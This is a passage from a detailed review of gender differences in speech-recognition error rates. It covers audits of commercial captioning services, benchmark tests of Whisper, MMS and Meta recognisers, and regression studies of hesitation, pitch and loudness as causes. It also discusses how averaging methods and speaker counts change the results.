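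Pitch cannot account for this result. When the analysis controlled for gender, higher-pitched voices had slightly more errors, which on its own would put women at a disadvantage. This trend is consistent with high voices giving a recogniser less information, but something else outweighed it. Dubois and colleagues suggest that women may speak more formally than men, especially in a rehearsed talk where they risk being stereotyped, but they did not measure formality directly.

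The researchers sent their results to the companies. YouTube and Microsoft replied that the findings agreed with their internal tests. Webex attributed its high error rate to the lecture-style talks, which its product had not been trained on. The other platforms made no specific comment.

Rai, Jaiswal and Mukherjee (2023), in *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates*, found a smaller gap in the same direction in 9,860 English-language lectures from Indian universities. They compared YouTube's captions and OpenAI's Whisper with the published transcripts. Both did worse on men, and on YouTube the median error rates differed by 0.9 percentage points. The lectures total 8,740 hours, but only about 18 of the 332 lecturers were women. They used software to infer each lecturer's gender from the name, with a claimed accuracy of 96%. At that rate about 13 of the 332 labels would be wrong,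 and even a few men mislabelled as women could noticeably change the women's error rate.

### One set of dialects, two services

Two services can give opposite results for similar speakers. Jimenez and Kern reprint figures from a study by Markl, which tested Google's and Amazon's transcription services on nine dialects from Britain and Ireland. The table shows the gender gap for eight of them. It omits Leeds because the printed word error rate of 0.9 for women on Google looks like a misprint.

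| Dialect | Gap on Google | Gap on Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Belfast | −2 points | +22 points |
| Bradford Punjabi | −3 points | +7 points |
| Cambridge | +5 points | +3 points |
| Cardiff Welsh | +4 points | +4 points |
| Dublin | −5 points | −14 points |
| Liverpool | 0 points | +2 points |
| London West Indian | −8 points | +1 point |
| Newcastle | +2 points | +13 points |

The average gap across these dialects is about −1 point on Google and +5 on Amazon. The identical list of dialects suggests that both services processed the same recordings. If so, the speakers' voices and microphones cannot explain why Belfast women did much worse than Belfast men on one service and slightly better on the other, and the services must handle those voices differently. The gap also varies by dialect within a single service, since Amazon did much worse on men in Dublin, contrary to its usual pattern.

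### Spanish captions in 2026

Jimenez and Kern tested YouTube's Spanish captions. They took recordings of 278 speakers from seven Latin American countries and territories, joined them into half-hour blocks and uploaded these as videos with a black screen. The word error rate was 20% for women and 21% for men. Gender alone had no significant effect in their statistical models.

Even that one-point difference is partly due to the choice of speakers. The Puerto Rican recordings had the lowest WER, 16%, and every Puerto Rican speaker was a woman. A simple average of the other six countries gives 21.5% for women and 21.3% for men. When Jimenez and Kern counted wrong characters instead of wrong words, the error rate was higher for women (9.5%) than for men (8.5%).

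Loudness predicted errors better than gender or pitch did, and pitch was significant only in models that left loudness out. Loudness may not be the cause, however, because the measured level of a recording also depends on the microphone and the speaker's distance from it. The type of speech also differed, with the Mexican speakers giving TEDx talks and most of the others reading prepared sentences.

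Comparing the Spanish results with Tatman's can't establish that YouTube has closed its gender gap, because the language, the speakers and the task all changed along with the software. Tatman and Kasten had already found no reliable gap in 2017.

### Psychiatric interviews in India

*ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) tested eight systems on the most difficult recordings in any of these audits. Staff at an Indian psychiatric hospital had recorded 162 conversations between patients and clinicians in Hindi, Kannada and Indian English, using mobile phones in busy wards and consulting rooms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate system, with error rates of 14% in English, 19% in Hindi and 35% in Kannada.

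Their detailed figures for women and men are for a different system, Saarika 2.5 from the Indian company Sarvam, because it was the best of those that also gave the time of each word. Across all three languages its WER was 51.0% for men and 47.3% for women, a gap of −3.7 points. The separate languages disagreed:

| Language | Women's WER | Men's WER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 56.2% | 46.5% | +9.7 points |
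| Indian English | 44.4% | 47.3% | −2.8 points |
| Kannada | 49.9% | 59.8% | −9.9 points |

Kumar and colleagues report that women also did worse in Hindi on all the systems based on Whisper, by 2 to 10 points.

Saarika made more errors on patients' speech than on clinicians', which complicates the comparison between women and men. Patients tended to give short, hesitant or broken answers. Among patients, the WER was almost the same for women (62.6%) and men (63.2%). Among clinicians, it was 48.4% for women and 65.6% for men, but the study had only seven clinicians, so the difference may reflect a few individuals.

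The breakdown by role also conflicts with the overall figures. In Hindi, women did better than men both as patients and as clinicians, but worse overall. The overall figure for Hindi-speaking women, 56.2%, is higher than the figure for either female patients (55.0%) or female clinicians (45.2%), so different shares of patients among the women and men cannot explain the reversal. The two sets of figures must come from different calculations, and the Hindi result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

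Kumar and colleagues suggest that the overall error rate was higher for men because their voices are closer in frequency to background noise, but Tatman proposed in 2018 that noise masks women's voices more easily. A test would need to add the same noise at controlled levels to recordings of men and women, which these interviews did not allow.

### Why audits rarely identify a cause

Companies seldom disclose the data they use to train their speech recognisers. Tatman showed that public collections of speech often contain too few women, with men supplying about 69% of the speech in TIMIT, but could not find out whether this was also true of YouTube's training data. Dubois and colleagues likewise present their explanations as hypotheses. A company could test them by comparing versions of its recogniser trained on different data, but outsiders have access only to the finished product.

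The product may also change before anyone can repeat the test. YouTube's gap was +14 points in Tatman's accent videos and −2.1 points in the TED talks that Dubois and colleagues began testing in 2022. Better software could explain the difference, but so could the change from isolated words recorded at home to rehearsed talks on a professional stage. Separating the two effects would require running the same recordings through the service year after year. Such a project could start with the speaker labels and 5,922 machine transcripts that Dubois and colleagues have published. Even a current result may not apply to another product from the same company. YouTube had the lowest error rate of the three video platforms in their test, while Google Meet did worse than Zoom.

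Recording conditions can differ between women and men. In the accent videos, each person used their own equipment in their own room. Tatman treated these differences as random variation between speakers, which is valid only if the women's recordings were on average as good as the men's. With eight women and eight men per region, a few poor microphones could shift a regional average considerably.

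The tests suggest that speaking style affects whether women or men have more errors. Women had more in the tests of Ali's residents and Tatman's YouTubers, who worked from fixed texts. Men had more in the American interviews, the TED talks, the Indian lectures and Google's spoken searches, where people chose their own words. Jimenez and Kern mostly used read sentences and found almost no difference. Date alone cannot explain the pattern, because Google's result is older than Tatman's. But the tests also differed in language, service and recording quality, and there are too few of them to isolate one factor.

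### What errors cost users

Errors in captions affect how viewers judge the speaker. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 Americans one-minute clips, with sound, from talks by Indian entrepreneurs. Each viewer saw one clip with accurate subtitles and another with faulty ones from Google Meet, whose WER on these talks averaged 31%. On a five-point scale, the faulty subtitles lowered ratings of the speaker from 3.98 to 3.48 for speakers with an Indian accent and from 3.88 to 3.43 for those with an American one. Ratings of the talk's content also fell.

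The researchers used software to give the same men different accents, and found that the penalty for bad subtitles did not depend on the accent. A group with higher error rates would therefore be penalized more often simply because its members get faulty subtitles more often. All the speakers were men, so it is unknown whether the penalty is the same for women.

Other studies have measured how recognition errors harm Black speakers. Kadoma and colleagues cite work by Wenzel and colleagues in which errors left Black participants more self-conscious and with lower self-esteem than white participants. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that failures of voice technology made African American users feel like outsiders. Transcription errors can also make other software less accurate. D’Mello and colleagues at the University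 of Colorado Boulder studied a system that gives tutors automated feedback on their teaching. Whisper transcribed Black tutors less accurately than white tutors, and the programs that assessed the transcripts were then less accurate for Black tutors too.

The evidence that recognition errors harm women is mostly indirect. Ali warned that dictation errors could disproportionately affect female radiologists' accuracy and output, but the published results include only error rates, not time lost or mistakes that reached patients' files. The subtitle experiment compared accurate text with text in which nearly a third of the words were wrong, whereas most of the overall gender gaps in these audits are below four points. No study here measured whether a gap that size changes how viewers judge a speaker or how long users spend on corrections.

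## Benchmark tests of research systems and open models

A benchmark is a fixed collection of recordings with checked transcripts and labels describing the speakers. Researchers can download the recordings and many of the recognisers to rerun one another's tests, regroup the speakers and check whether a gender gap remains. In most benchmark tests since 2021, error rates were higher for men, but several of those gaps shrink or lose statistical significance when researchers look more closely at who the speakers were.

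### Dutch in 2021

In *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021) trained a Dutch recogniser on 483 hours of speech from 1,185 women and 1,678 men. The recogniser combined a neural acoustic model with hidden Markov models and took MFCCs as input. They tested it on the Jasmin collection, in which children, teenagers, older people and non-native speakers read aloud and talk to a machine.

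| Group (female, male speakers) | Reading: female, male WER | Gap | To a machine: female, male WER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native children (35, 36) | 34.8%, 35.7% | −0.9 | 43.5%, 43.3% | +0.2 |
| Native teenagers (31, 32) | 16.5%, 20.1% | −3.6 | 34.4%, 36.2% | −1.8 |
| Native over-65s (45, 23) | 22.3%, 27.9% | −5.6 | 37.8%, 42.5% | −4.7 |
| Non-native children (28, 25) | 54.3%, 55.9% | −1.6 | 60.9%, 62.1% | −1.2 |
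| Non-native adults (28, 17) | 57.3%, 56.1% | +1.2 | 61.2%, 61.5% | −0.3 |

Feng and colleagues write that the recogniser did better on female speech in every group, but their figures contain two small exceptions. Among native speakers, the gap was smallest between girls and boys, whose voices differ least, and largest between older women and older men. This pattern could reflect adult voices or adult speaking habits. A shortage of information in high voices would favour male speech instead, as would the male majority in the training data.

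Speaking style explains some of the results better. On two test sets from the same collection as the training data, error rates for women and men were almost equal in broadcast news (5.5% and 5.4%), but in telephone conversations they were 17.9% for women and 23.2% for men. Among native speakers in Jasmin, however, the average gap was similar in both speaking styles, at −3.7 points when they read and −3.3 when they talked to the machine.

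Results for smaller groups were erratic. Among children from the south of the Netherlands, the WER for nine girls reading aloud was 10.9 points higher than for eleven boys. Among older southerners, the WER for ten women was 8 points lower than for six men.

### Whisper and MMS across languages

van Zee, van Zee and Søgaard (2024), in *Group Fairness in Multilingual Speech Recognition Models*, tested eight open models from two families, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS). Their recordings came from Common Voice, for which volunteers read sentences aloud, and VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches in the European Parliament. In 651 experiments they found a significant gender gap 29% of the time. Women were worse off in 11% of cases and men in 17%, a mixture of directions like the one that Attanasio and colleagues found in 19 languages.

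If there were no real gaps, valid tests at the usual 5% threshold would still report one about 5% of the time, so 29% is far more than chance would produce. But van Zee and colleagues do not describe adjusting for speakers who contributed several recordings, and they ran the same recordings through several models, so the 651 results are far from independent.

One of their tables gives Whisper's word error rates on Common Voice as 31.2% for women and 33.9% for men in English, 37.5% and 37.9% in Spanish, and 53.2% and 48.7% in Portuguese. For Hong Kong Chinese the rates are 207% and 130%. At those rates Whisper makes more errors than there are words and is unusable for everyone, so the gap is weak evidence about gender.

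Their main finding was that the relative gap tended to grow with model size. Larger models also make fewer errors, which raises the relative gap even if the difference in percentage points stays the same. The finding does not mean that larger models transcribe women's or men's speech less accurately.

Gender disparities were largest among younger speakers, mostly to the disadvantage of young men. Among the 1,829 Spanish speakers labelled by gender, age and dialect, there was no gender gap on average, but there were gaps within almost every dialect. Recognition was poor for women under 40 in Mexican Spanish and for men under 40 in Andean Spanish.

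Dialect and gender also interact in American English. According to Georgia Tech (2024), a study led by its doctoral student Camille Harris ran three recognisers on material from Spotify podcasts to compare Standard American English with African American Vernacular English, Chicano English and Spanglish. Men who spoke one of the three minority dialects had the least accurate transcripts of any group, much as Black men did in Koenecke and colleagues' audit of commercial services.

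How often people switched dialect may have contributed. In an earlier poster, Harris, Mgbahurike and Yang (2024) reported better recognition of minority dialects when speakers also switched into Standard American English. They noted as a limitation that the women and men in their data switched at different rates.

### Fair-Speech and its uneven groups

Meta built a collection specifically for comparing groups of speakers. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, describe how the company paid 593 people in the United States, 321 women and 272 men, to record voice commands in their own words. The collection, Fair-Speech, has about 26,500 recordings. All four recognisers that they tested did worse on men:

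| Recogniser | Women's WER | Men's WER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, trained on 29,800 hours of transcribed video | 6.76% | 12.06% | −5.30 |
| Meta, trained on over 2 million hours, mostly without human transcripts | 3.82% | 5.75% | −1.93 |
| Whisper small | 5.16% | 13.30% | −8.14 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.86% | 7.91% | −4.05 |

Veliche and colleagues also analysed the second recogniser's results with a method from *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021), which allows for some individuals being harder to recognise than others. Men's word error rate was then 1.39 times women's (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.53), a statistically significant gap. They relate the gap to the sociolinguistic finding that women tend to use more standard speech.

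Ethnicity may be another cause of the gender difference. Far more of the recordings by Black speakers came from men than from women, and Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 9.5% on Black speakers and about 4% on everyone else. The regression for gender did not include ethnicity.

However, ethnicity cannot account for the whole gap. Even if every Black speaker in Fair-Speech were a man, the difference in ethnicity alone would produce a gap of about −3.6 points on Whisper large-v2, weighted by number of recordings, compared with the −4.05 that Veliche and colleagues measured. Some of the Black speakers were women, so the true contribution must be smaller. A few extreme speakers may also have added to the gap. Some people had an average WER above 100%, and each such man would add roughly a third of a point to the men's rate if it were averaged over speakers.

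Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, reanalysed the collection with three open models: Whisper medium and two based on Meta's wav2vec 2.0. They left out noisy recordings and speakers with extreme error rates, then compared women with men of the same age group, ethnicity, income group and first language. The overall gender gap was no longer significant. In some combinations of these characteristics women had much higher error rates than men, and in others much lower. The disadvantage of Black speakers remained after the same kind of matching.

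Herron and colleagues conclude that they can reasonably rule out a broad effect of gender, but their data can't support such a strong conclusion. Seven ethnic groups, four age groups and three income groups make 84 combinations, before counting first languages. With 593 speakers, each combination has an average of three or four women and as many men, so they could easily have missed a moderate gap. Their reanalysis does show that Fair-Speech's raw gap is a poor estimate of the effect of gender alone.

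### Pruned speech language models

Shrinking a model can widen its gender gap on Fair-Speech. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026) studies recognisers in which a Whisper encoder passes its output to a large language model, which writes the transcript. Such systems are expensive to run, so developers prune them. The researchers removed the encoder's top layers two at a time. After each cut, they used read English speech from Common Voice to retrain the small network that connects the encoder to the language model.

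Removing eight of the largest encoder's 32 layers widened the gender gap on Fair-Speech from −3.3 to −11.1 points and raised the overall WER from 21.6% to 37.6%. The gap more than tripled while the overall WER less than doubled, so the gap also widened relative to the error rate. At the first cut, women's results improved slightly and men's did not.

Ethnicity may explain much of this. Black speakers, who are disproportionately men in this collection, had the largest increase of any ethnic group, from 27.2% to 51.0%. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed each trait separately and not in combination. Their significance tests compare a pruned model with the full one, not women with men, and they trained each model only once.

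The results on Common Voice were less dramatic. In Dutch, with 1,163 recordings by women and 3,372 by men, men's WER was about 1.3 times women's at every stage of pruning. The overall WER rose by about half, from 12.7% to 19.4%, so the gap in percentage points between men and women also grew by about half. In Danish, the full model had a WER of 33.0% for women and 36.0% for men, but the researchers drew no conclusion because they had too little audio from women.

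### Phoneme recognisers on four collections

A phoneme recogniser transcribes speech sounds instead of words, so it has less help from vocabulary and grammar. Its errors should therefore be a sensitive test of whether high-pitched vowels are harder to identify. Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026) tested two open systems, ZIPA and WhisperIPA, in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They measured the phoneme error rate, which counts wrong sounds the way WER counts wrong words, and averaged it by speaker. The table gives women's rate minus men's, in percentage points.

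| Collection | Speech | ZIPA | WhisperIPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonos | Read voice commands, American English | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| EdAcc | Conversations in many English accents | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| CORAAL | Interviews in African American English | −2.5 | +1.1 |
| WAXAL | Spontaneous speech in Shona, a language of southern Africa | +6.7 | −14.9 |

Only ZIPA's gap in Shona was statistically significant (p < 0.01). WhisperIPA's gap on the same collection was more than twice as large and in the opposite direction, but its results were too variable to rule out chance. Saha and colleagues point to the small sample of men, 52. If the eight comparisons are treated as independent, there is about an 8% chance that at least one would pass the 1% threshold by luck. The Shona result is worth following up, but it is weak evidence about women's voices, especially as WhisperIPA did not reproduce it.

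On the interviews in African American English, neither phoneme recogniser shows a gender gap as large as the 11 points Koenecke and colleagues found among Black speakers from the same corpus, though the systems and the measure are different.

The scoring can also penalise a recogniser for correctly writing down a regional pronunciation, because Saha and colleagues had no hand-made phonetic transcripts and used software to convert the written words into standard pronunciations. The pattern by gender stayed much the same when they used a more lenient score that forgives confusions between similar sounds.

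### How the measure changes the result

Researchers can average the same errors in several ways. If one woman says 900 words with a word error rate (WER) of 5% and another says 100 words with a WER of 45%, pooling their words gives a WER of 9%, while averaging the two speakers' rates gives 25%. If two men both have a WER of 15%, the gap (women's WER minus men's) is −6 percentage points by the first method and +10 by the second. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging within each speaker first, so that people who talk more don't dominate their group's average.

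Averaging error rates over recordings distorts results in a different way, because one wrong word is half of a two-word command but only 5% of a twenty-word sentence. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* that the median WER was lower than the mean within most groups of Dutch speakers, because a few very badly recognised recordings raised the mean. They recommend reporting the spread of error rates as well as the average.

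Relative gaps depend on the denominator. On Fair-Speech, Whisper large-v2 has an error rate of 3.86% for women and 7.91% for men, a difference of 4.05 points. Veliche and colleagues divide this difference by the men's rate and report a gap of 51%. Dividing it by the women's rate gives 105%, so Herron and colleagues describe men's error rate as about 100% worse.

Absolute and relative gaps can also move in opposite directions. As Kolluri and colleagues pruned their largest model, the difference in error rates between Black and Asian speakers grew from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 1.99 to 1.92. Judged by the ratio alone, the pruned model would seem slightly fairer, although it got half of Black speakers' words wrong.

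A small gender gap can mean that a system transcribes women and men equally badly. Patel and colleagues did not report results by gender, but they found this pattern when they compared children, teenagers, older adults and non-native speakers with a reference group of native Dutch adults. When the speakers were conversing or talking to a machine, Whisper small had an average WER of 55.7% on the other groups and 54.1% on the reference group, a difference of 1.6 points. Further training on Dutch adults lowered the average for the other groups to 48.6% and the reference group's rate to 22.7%. Measured by the difference between the two rates, bias rose to 25.9 points, although four of the five other groups had better transcripts than before.

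### Many recordings, few speakers

A collection can hold thousands of recordings but have few speakers. If one man has a strong accent, the recogniser will probably do badly on all his recordings, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence about men than one recording from each of a hundred men. A statistical test that treats every recording as independent will therefore overstate the certainty of its result.

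Liu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated data in which the two groups had identical true error rates. Each group had 100 speakers and 5,000 recordings. When individuals differed considerably in how hard they were to recognise, the usual method reported a significant gap in 42.6% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. Their alternative brought this down to 5.2%. It is a regression that models the number of errors in each recording:

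log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect

The speaker effect is a random amount by which a person is easier or harder to recognise than the group's average, and it is the same for all of that person's recordings. Researchers can add terms for traits such as age or dialect.

They then trained one recogniser on LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of audiobook readings, and another on voice commands. The table gives men's WER divided by women's, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio above 1 means that the error rate was higher for men.

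| Test set | Speakers | Usual method | With speaker effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 40 | 0.86 (0.76–0.97) | 0.88 (0.67–1.14) |
| LibriSpeech, other | 33 | 1.34 (1.23–1.46) | 1.28 (0.93–1.76) |
| Voice commands | 95 | 1.08 (0.99–1.20) | 1.15 (0.78–1.72) |

Under the usual method, the same recogniser is significantly worse for women on the clean half of LibriSpeech and significantly worse for men on the other half. Neither gap is significant once differences between individual speakers are taken into account. When Liu and colleagues also accounted for the text each person read, the ratio between women's and men's error rates on the clean half moved to 1.01, so the women's apparent disadvantage there may have come from harder passages.

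Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

n = 2 × (zα + zβ)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap to be detected and σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers. The two z values depend on the risks of a false alarm and of a missed gap that the researcher accepts. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. With a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 35 speakers per group. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap of 4 points would need about 220 speakers per group and a gap of 2 points about 880.

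Error rates vary less between speakers when the speech is clean and easy, so a benchmark needs fewer speakers to detect a gender gap. But most gender gaps in these benchmarks are below five points, and Fair-Speech is one of the few collections with enough speakers to detect them reliably. Longer recordings help only a little, because they make each speaker's error rate more precise without adding speakers.

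### Results by language and type of speech

Reviews of this literature disagree about whether most studies found better recognition for women or for men. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most had found better recognition of women. Patel and colleagues, from the same Dutch university and with one author in common, wrote in 2025 that most had found higher error rates for women. Herron and colleagues list Tatman and Kasten's test of YouTube and Bing among the studies showing significantly worse results for women, although that test found no reliable gender difference.

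Speech recognition systems made more errors on Dutch men's speech than on Dutch women's even when the speakers read aloud, both in the Jasmin collection and in Common Voice. These results weaken a pattern from the commercial audits, in which systems tended to make more errors on women's speech when speakers worked from fixed texts.

| Study | Language | Type of speech | Gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|
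| Feng and colleagues | Dutch | Reading, talking to a machine | Negative in 8 of 10 comparisons |
| Liu and colleagues | English | Audiobooks, voice commands | Both directions, none significant with speaker effects |
| van Zee and colleagues | Many | Reading, parliamentary speeches | Significantly negative in 17% of tests, positive in 11% |
| Harris and colleagues | American English | Podcast material | Negative in minority dialects |
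| Veliche and colleagues | American English | Voice commands | Negative, significant |
| Herron and colleagues | American English | The same voice commands | Not significant after matching |
| Saha and colleagues | English | Read commands, conversations, interviews | Both directions, none significant (phonemes) |
| Saha and colleagues | Shona | Spontaneous speech | Positive and significant on one system, negative on the other (phonemes) |
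| Kolluri and colleagues | American English | The same voice commands | Negative, wider after pruning |
| Kolluri and colleagues | Dutch | Reading | Negative, steady ratio |

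## Statistical studies of what explains the errors

Benchmark results can show that average error rates differ between women and men, but they don't explain why. Some researchers have measured properties of the speech, such as hesitation, loudness and pitch, to find out which accompany errors. They can then check whether the difference between women and men disappears once they allow for those properties. The early studies of this kind mostly tried to explain why recognisers made more errors on men's speech, because that was the pattern in their data.

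### Men's hesitations and pronunciations

In *Do speech recognizers prefer female speakers?*, Adda-Decker and Lamel (2005) compared results for men and women on about 20 hours of American English and French from prepared broadcasts and spontaneous telephone calls. WER was consistently lower for women, by 0.7 to 7 percentage points depending on the language and type of speech. To look for causes, they examined 4,000 hours of training recordings in which software had identified how speakers pronounced words. Women kept more consistently to standard pronunciations, while men produced more repetitions and filled pauses, such as "um" and "uh". Men's words were also slightly shorter, according to a summary by Goldwater and colleagues.

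Men hesitate more, but that doesn't show that hesitation causes errors. Nobody had carefully tested whether an "um" or a repeated word makes the words around it harder to recognise. Goldwater and colleagues tested this on 72 telephone conversations between 144 Americans, using the output of the SRI and Cambridge recognisers from 2004.

Word error rate (WER) describes a whole passage, so studying individual words requires a score for each one. A word that the recogniser substituted or deleted counts as one error. An inserted word has no counterpart in the transcript, so its error is split between the words on either side, weighted so that the total matches the ordinary WER. The table gives the resulting error rates for about 71,600 complete words.

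| Words | SRI | Cambridge | Share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.2% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Spoken by men | 19.8% | 18.1% | 49.6% |
| Spoken by women | 16.7% | 15.3% | 50.4% |
| Just before a broken-off word | 32.2% | 29.2% | 1.4% |
| Repeated, except the last repetition | 28.4% | 28.6% | 1.2% |
| Last word of a repetition | 12.8% | 11.8% | 1.1% |
| Just before "um" or "uh" | 16.7% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
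| Just after "um" or "uh" | 16.8% | 15.3% | 1.8% |

The gender gap was −3.1 points on the SRI system and −2.8 points on the Cambridge system. The effects of hesitations varied widely. In "I I I think", the first two instances of "I" were hard to recognise, while the third was easier than the average word. Words next to an "um" were no harder to recognise than other words.

These figures suggest that hesitation explains only a small part of the gap. The two kinds that raise error rates, words before a broken-off word and early repetitions, make up 2.6% of the total. Even if men had spoken all of them, these words would have raised men's error rate on the SRI system by only about 0.6 points. Filled pauses, which Adda-Decker and Lamel also found more often in men's speech, would not have raised it.

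### Testing many factors together

Comparing one factor at a time can mislead, because the factors overlap. People tend to draw out a word before saying "um", for example, and recognisers do better on longer words, so the benefit of the extra length can hide any harm from the hesitation. Goldwater and colleagues therefore put all their factors into a single regression. It predicts the probability p that a recogniser gets a particular word wrong:

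log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + … + speaker effect + word effect

The odds of an error are p / (1 − p). A word with a 20% chance of error has odds of 0.25, or one wrong for every four right. Each x is a measured property, such as the word's duration or whether a man said it, and b is its weight in the regression. For a yes-or-no property, e^b is the odds ratio, the factor by which that property multiplies the odds. An odds ratio of 1.2 would raise the odds in this example to 0.30 and the chance of error to 23%.

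The speaker effect again allows for people who are unusually hard to recognise, and the word effect does the same for words. For numerical properties, the researchers allowed curved relationships, since both very low and very high values might cause errors. They then removed, one at a time, factors that did not significantly improve the fit.

In the combined regression, hesitations multiplied the odds of an error by up to 3.7. Words just before an "um" now had more errors than comparable words on both systems, which confirms that their longer duration had been masking the hesitation's effect. Duration mattered far more than speaking rate, and words of moderately long duration were the easiest to recognise.

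In a model that included other factors, the difference in error rates between men and women lost most of its statistical significance. On the SRI system, being a man multiplied the odds of an error by 1.2, but the p-value rose from below .0001 to .04. On the Cambridge system, gender was no longer significant and was dropped from the model. Goldwater and colleagues conclude that hesitation and duration account for much of the gap.

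The size of the SRI result supports that conclusion less well than the p-value does. Error rates of 19.8% and 16.7% correspond to odds of 0.247 and 0.200, so the odds ratio was only about 1.23 before any adjustment. Comparing this with the adjusted odds ratio is rough, because the regression used about 60,600 words, leaving out contractions, and because an odds ratio between otherwise similar speakers tends to be larger than one between group averages. The adjustment may therefore have removed more of the gap than the two ratios suggest, but they don't indicate that it removed most of it. For the Cambridge system, the final regression does not estimate the effect of sex, and a non-significant effect is not necessarily small.

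Part of the change in significance arose because the first test shuffled individual words between two groups, as if each word came from a different person. The speaker effect corrects for this, and that correction alone would have weakened the evidence for a gender gap, whatever the role of hesitation.

Differences between individual speakers mattered much more than sex in explaining the errors. Removing the speaker effect worsened the regression's fit about four times as much as removing sex and every kind of hesitation together. The two systems also tended to have high error rates for the same people, and their error rates for each speaker had a correlation of 0.92.

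Goldwater and colleagues suggest two reasons why recognizers might still make more errors on men's speech after the adjustment: women space their vowels more widely, and men's pronunciation is less standard. The regression did not measure the second, because it counted how many pronunciations a dictionary listed for a word, not which one the speaker used.

*Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) tests the effect of pronunciation directly. Alignment software labelled each target word as having its original or a reduced pronunciation, and a regression then related the error rate to this label, age group and gender, with random effects for speakers and words. Reduced pronunciations had more errors, and gender had no significant effect. This result would be expected if pronunciation explained men's higher error rate, but also if the recogniser was equally accurate for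 women and men even before accounting for pronunciation. A stronger test would compare the gender effect with and without pronunciation in the regression.

### Pitch compared with the speaker's own sex

Before entering pitch into their regression, Goldwater and colleagues subtracted the average pitch for speakers of the same sex. They found more errors in words spoken at a higher pitch, but because of this adjustment, the result does not show that women's higher average pitch makes their speech harder to recognize.

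With the Australian averages of 199 Hz for women and 115 Hz for men, an average woman and an average man would both score 0, while a woman at 229 Hz and a man at 145 Hz would both score +30. The pitch measure leaves out the 84 Hz difference between the averages. Any effect of that difference on errors is counted as part of the effect of sex, along with every other unmeasured difference between the two groups. The study therefore cannot show whether women's higher pitch causes errors, but it does show that any harm was too small to outweigh women's advantages on these two systems, both of which had separate acoustic models for women and men and corrected for vocal tract length.

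The researchers measured pitch this way for two reasons. It removed the correlation between pitch and sex, which would have complicated the regression, and relative pitch was more systematically related to errors than pitch in hertz. The second reason would make sense if errors rise with pitch within each sex but women have fewer errors overall. If everyone's pitch were pooled in hertz, women's higher pitch would then be associated with fewer errors, which would partly offset the rise within each sex.

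When pitch was the only factor, errors rose steadily with it. In the combined regression, the error rate was stable over the common pitch range and rose only at the high end. The regression doesn't separate people with high voices from people who raised their pitch on a particular word, perhaps in excitement. The effect may also differ from person to person. In separate regressions for two speakers, one had far more errors on high-pitched words and the other had almost no change.

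Jitter is the variation in length from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, and is a sign of creaky voice. Goldwater and colleagues included it because of the reported spread of creaky voice among young American women. Ordinary amounts of jitter made little difference, but errors increased at the extremes, even after adjustment for the other factors. Very creaky words may therefore be harder to recognise. Because the regression treats the effect of jitter as the same for everyone, it cannot show whether creaky voice is harder to recognise in women than in men.

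### Peaks in pitch on the telephone

In an earlier study, *Prosodic and other cues to speech recognition failures*, Hirschberg, Litman and Swerts (2004) analysed 2,328 turns from calls by 16 women and 23 men to TOOT, an experimental telephone service for train times. For each caller, they compared the turns that the service recognised perfectly with those in which it made an error, rather than comparing women with men.

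Callers' highest pitch was on average 26 Hz higher in turns with a recognition error than in turns without one. Their mean pitch was only 1.6 Hz higher, which was not statistically significant.

Turn length alone could explain the link between pitch peaks and errors. Misrecognised turns were 2.1 seconds longer, while the average turn lasted only 1.9 seconds. Longer turns contain more words that could be misrecognised, and one wrong word was enough to count the whole turn as misrecognised. Longer turns also give the caller's pitch more time to reach a peak.

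Another possible explanation was that callers were over-articulating after a failure, speaking slowly and loudly with exaggerated intonation, which is known to make recognition worse. Hirschberg and colleagues listened for this and marked signs of it in about a quarter of the turns. The service misrecognised 59.5% of those turns and 32.8% of the rest. But when they left out the marked turns, the misrecognised turns still had higher peaks than the correctly recognised ones.

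The researchers repeated the comparison on about 3,000 turns from W99, a telephone service for conference registration. Its records did not identify callers, so the researchers pooled all the turns. Pitch peaks were again higher in misrecognised turns, by 24 Hz, but mean pitch was almost the same. This suggests that the recogniser did not fail much more often on women, because a larger share of women's turns among the errors would have raised the mean pitch. The evidence is indirect, since nobody recorded how many callers were women.

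Hirschberg and colleagues suspected that the speech of women, children and non-native speakers might differ in pitch and timing from the recordings used to train most recognisers, but their analysis doesn't test this. They trained software to predict which TOOT turns had gone wrong. The best version used pitch, loudness, timing and information from the recogniser, and its predictions were wrong 8.6% of the time. Adding the caller's gender did not improve them.

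### Loudness, voice quality and age

More recent regressions have examined groups whose speech is often misrecognised. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) ran two sizes of Whisper on recordings of 42 women and 41 men, mostly in their seventies, reading a fixed list of commands to Amazon's Alexa. Some had dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Everyone read the same words, so vocabulary cannot explain differences in error rates between speakers.

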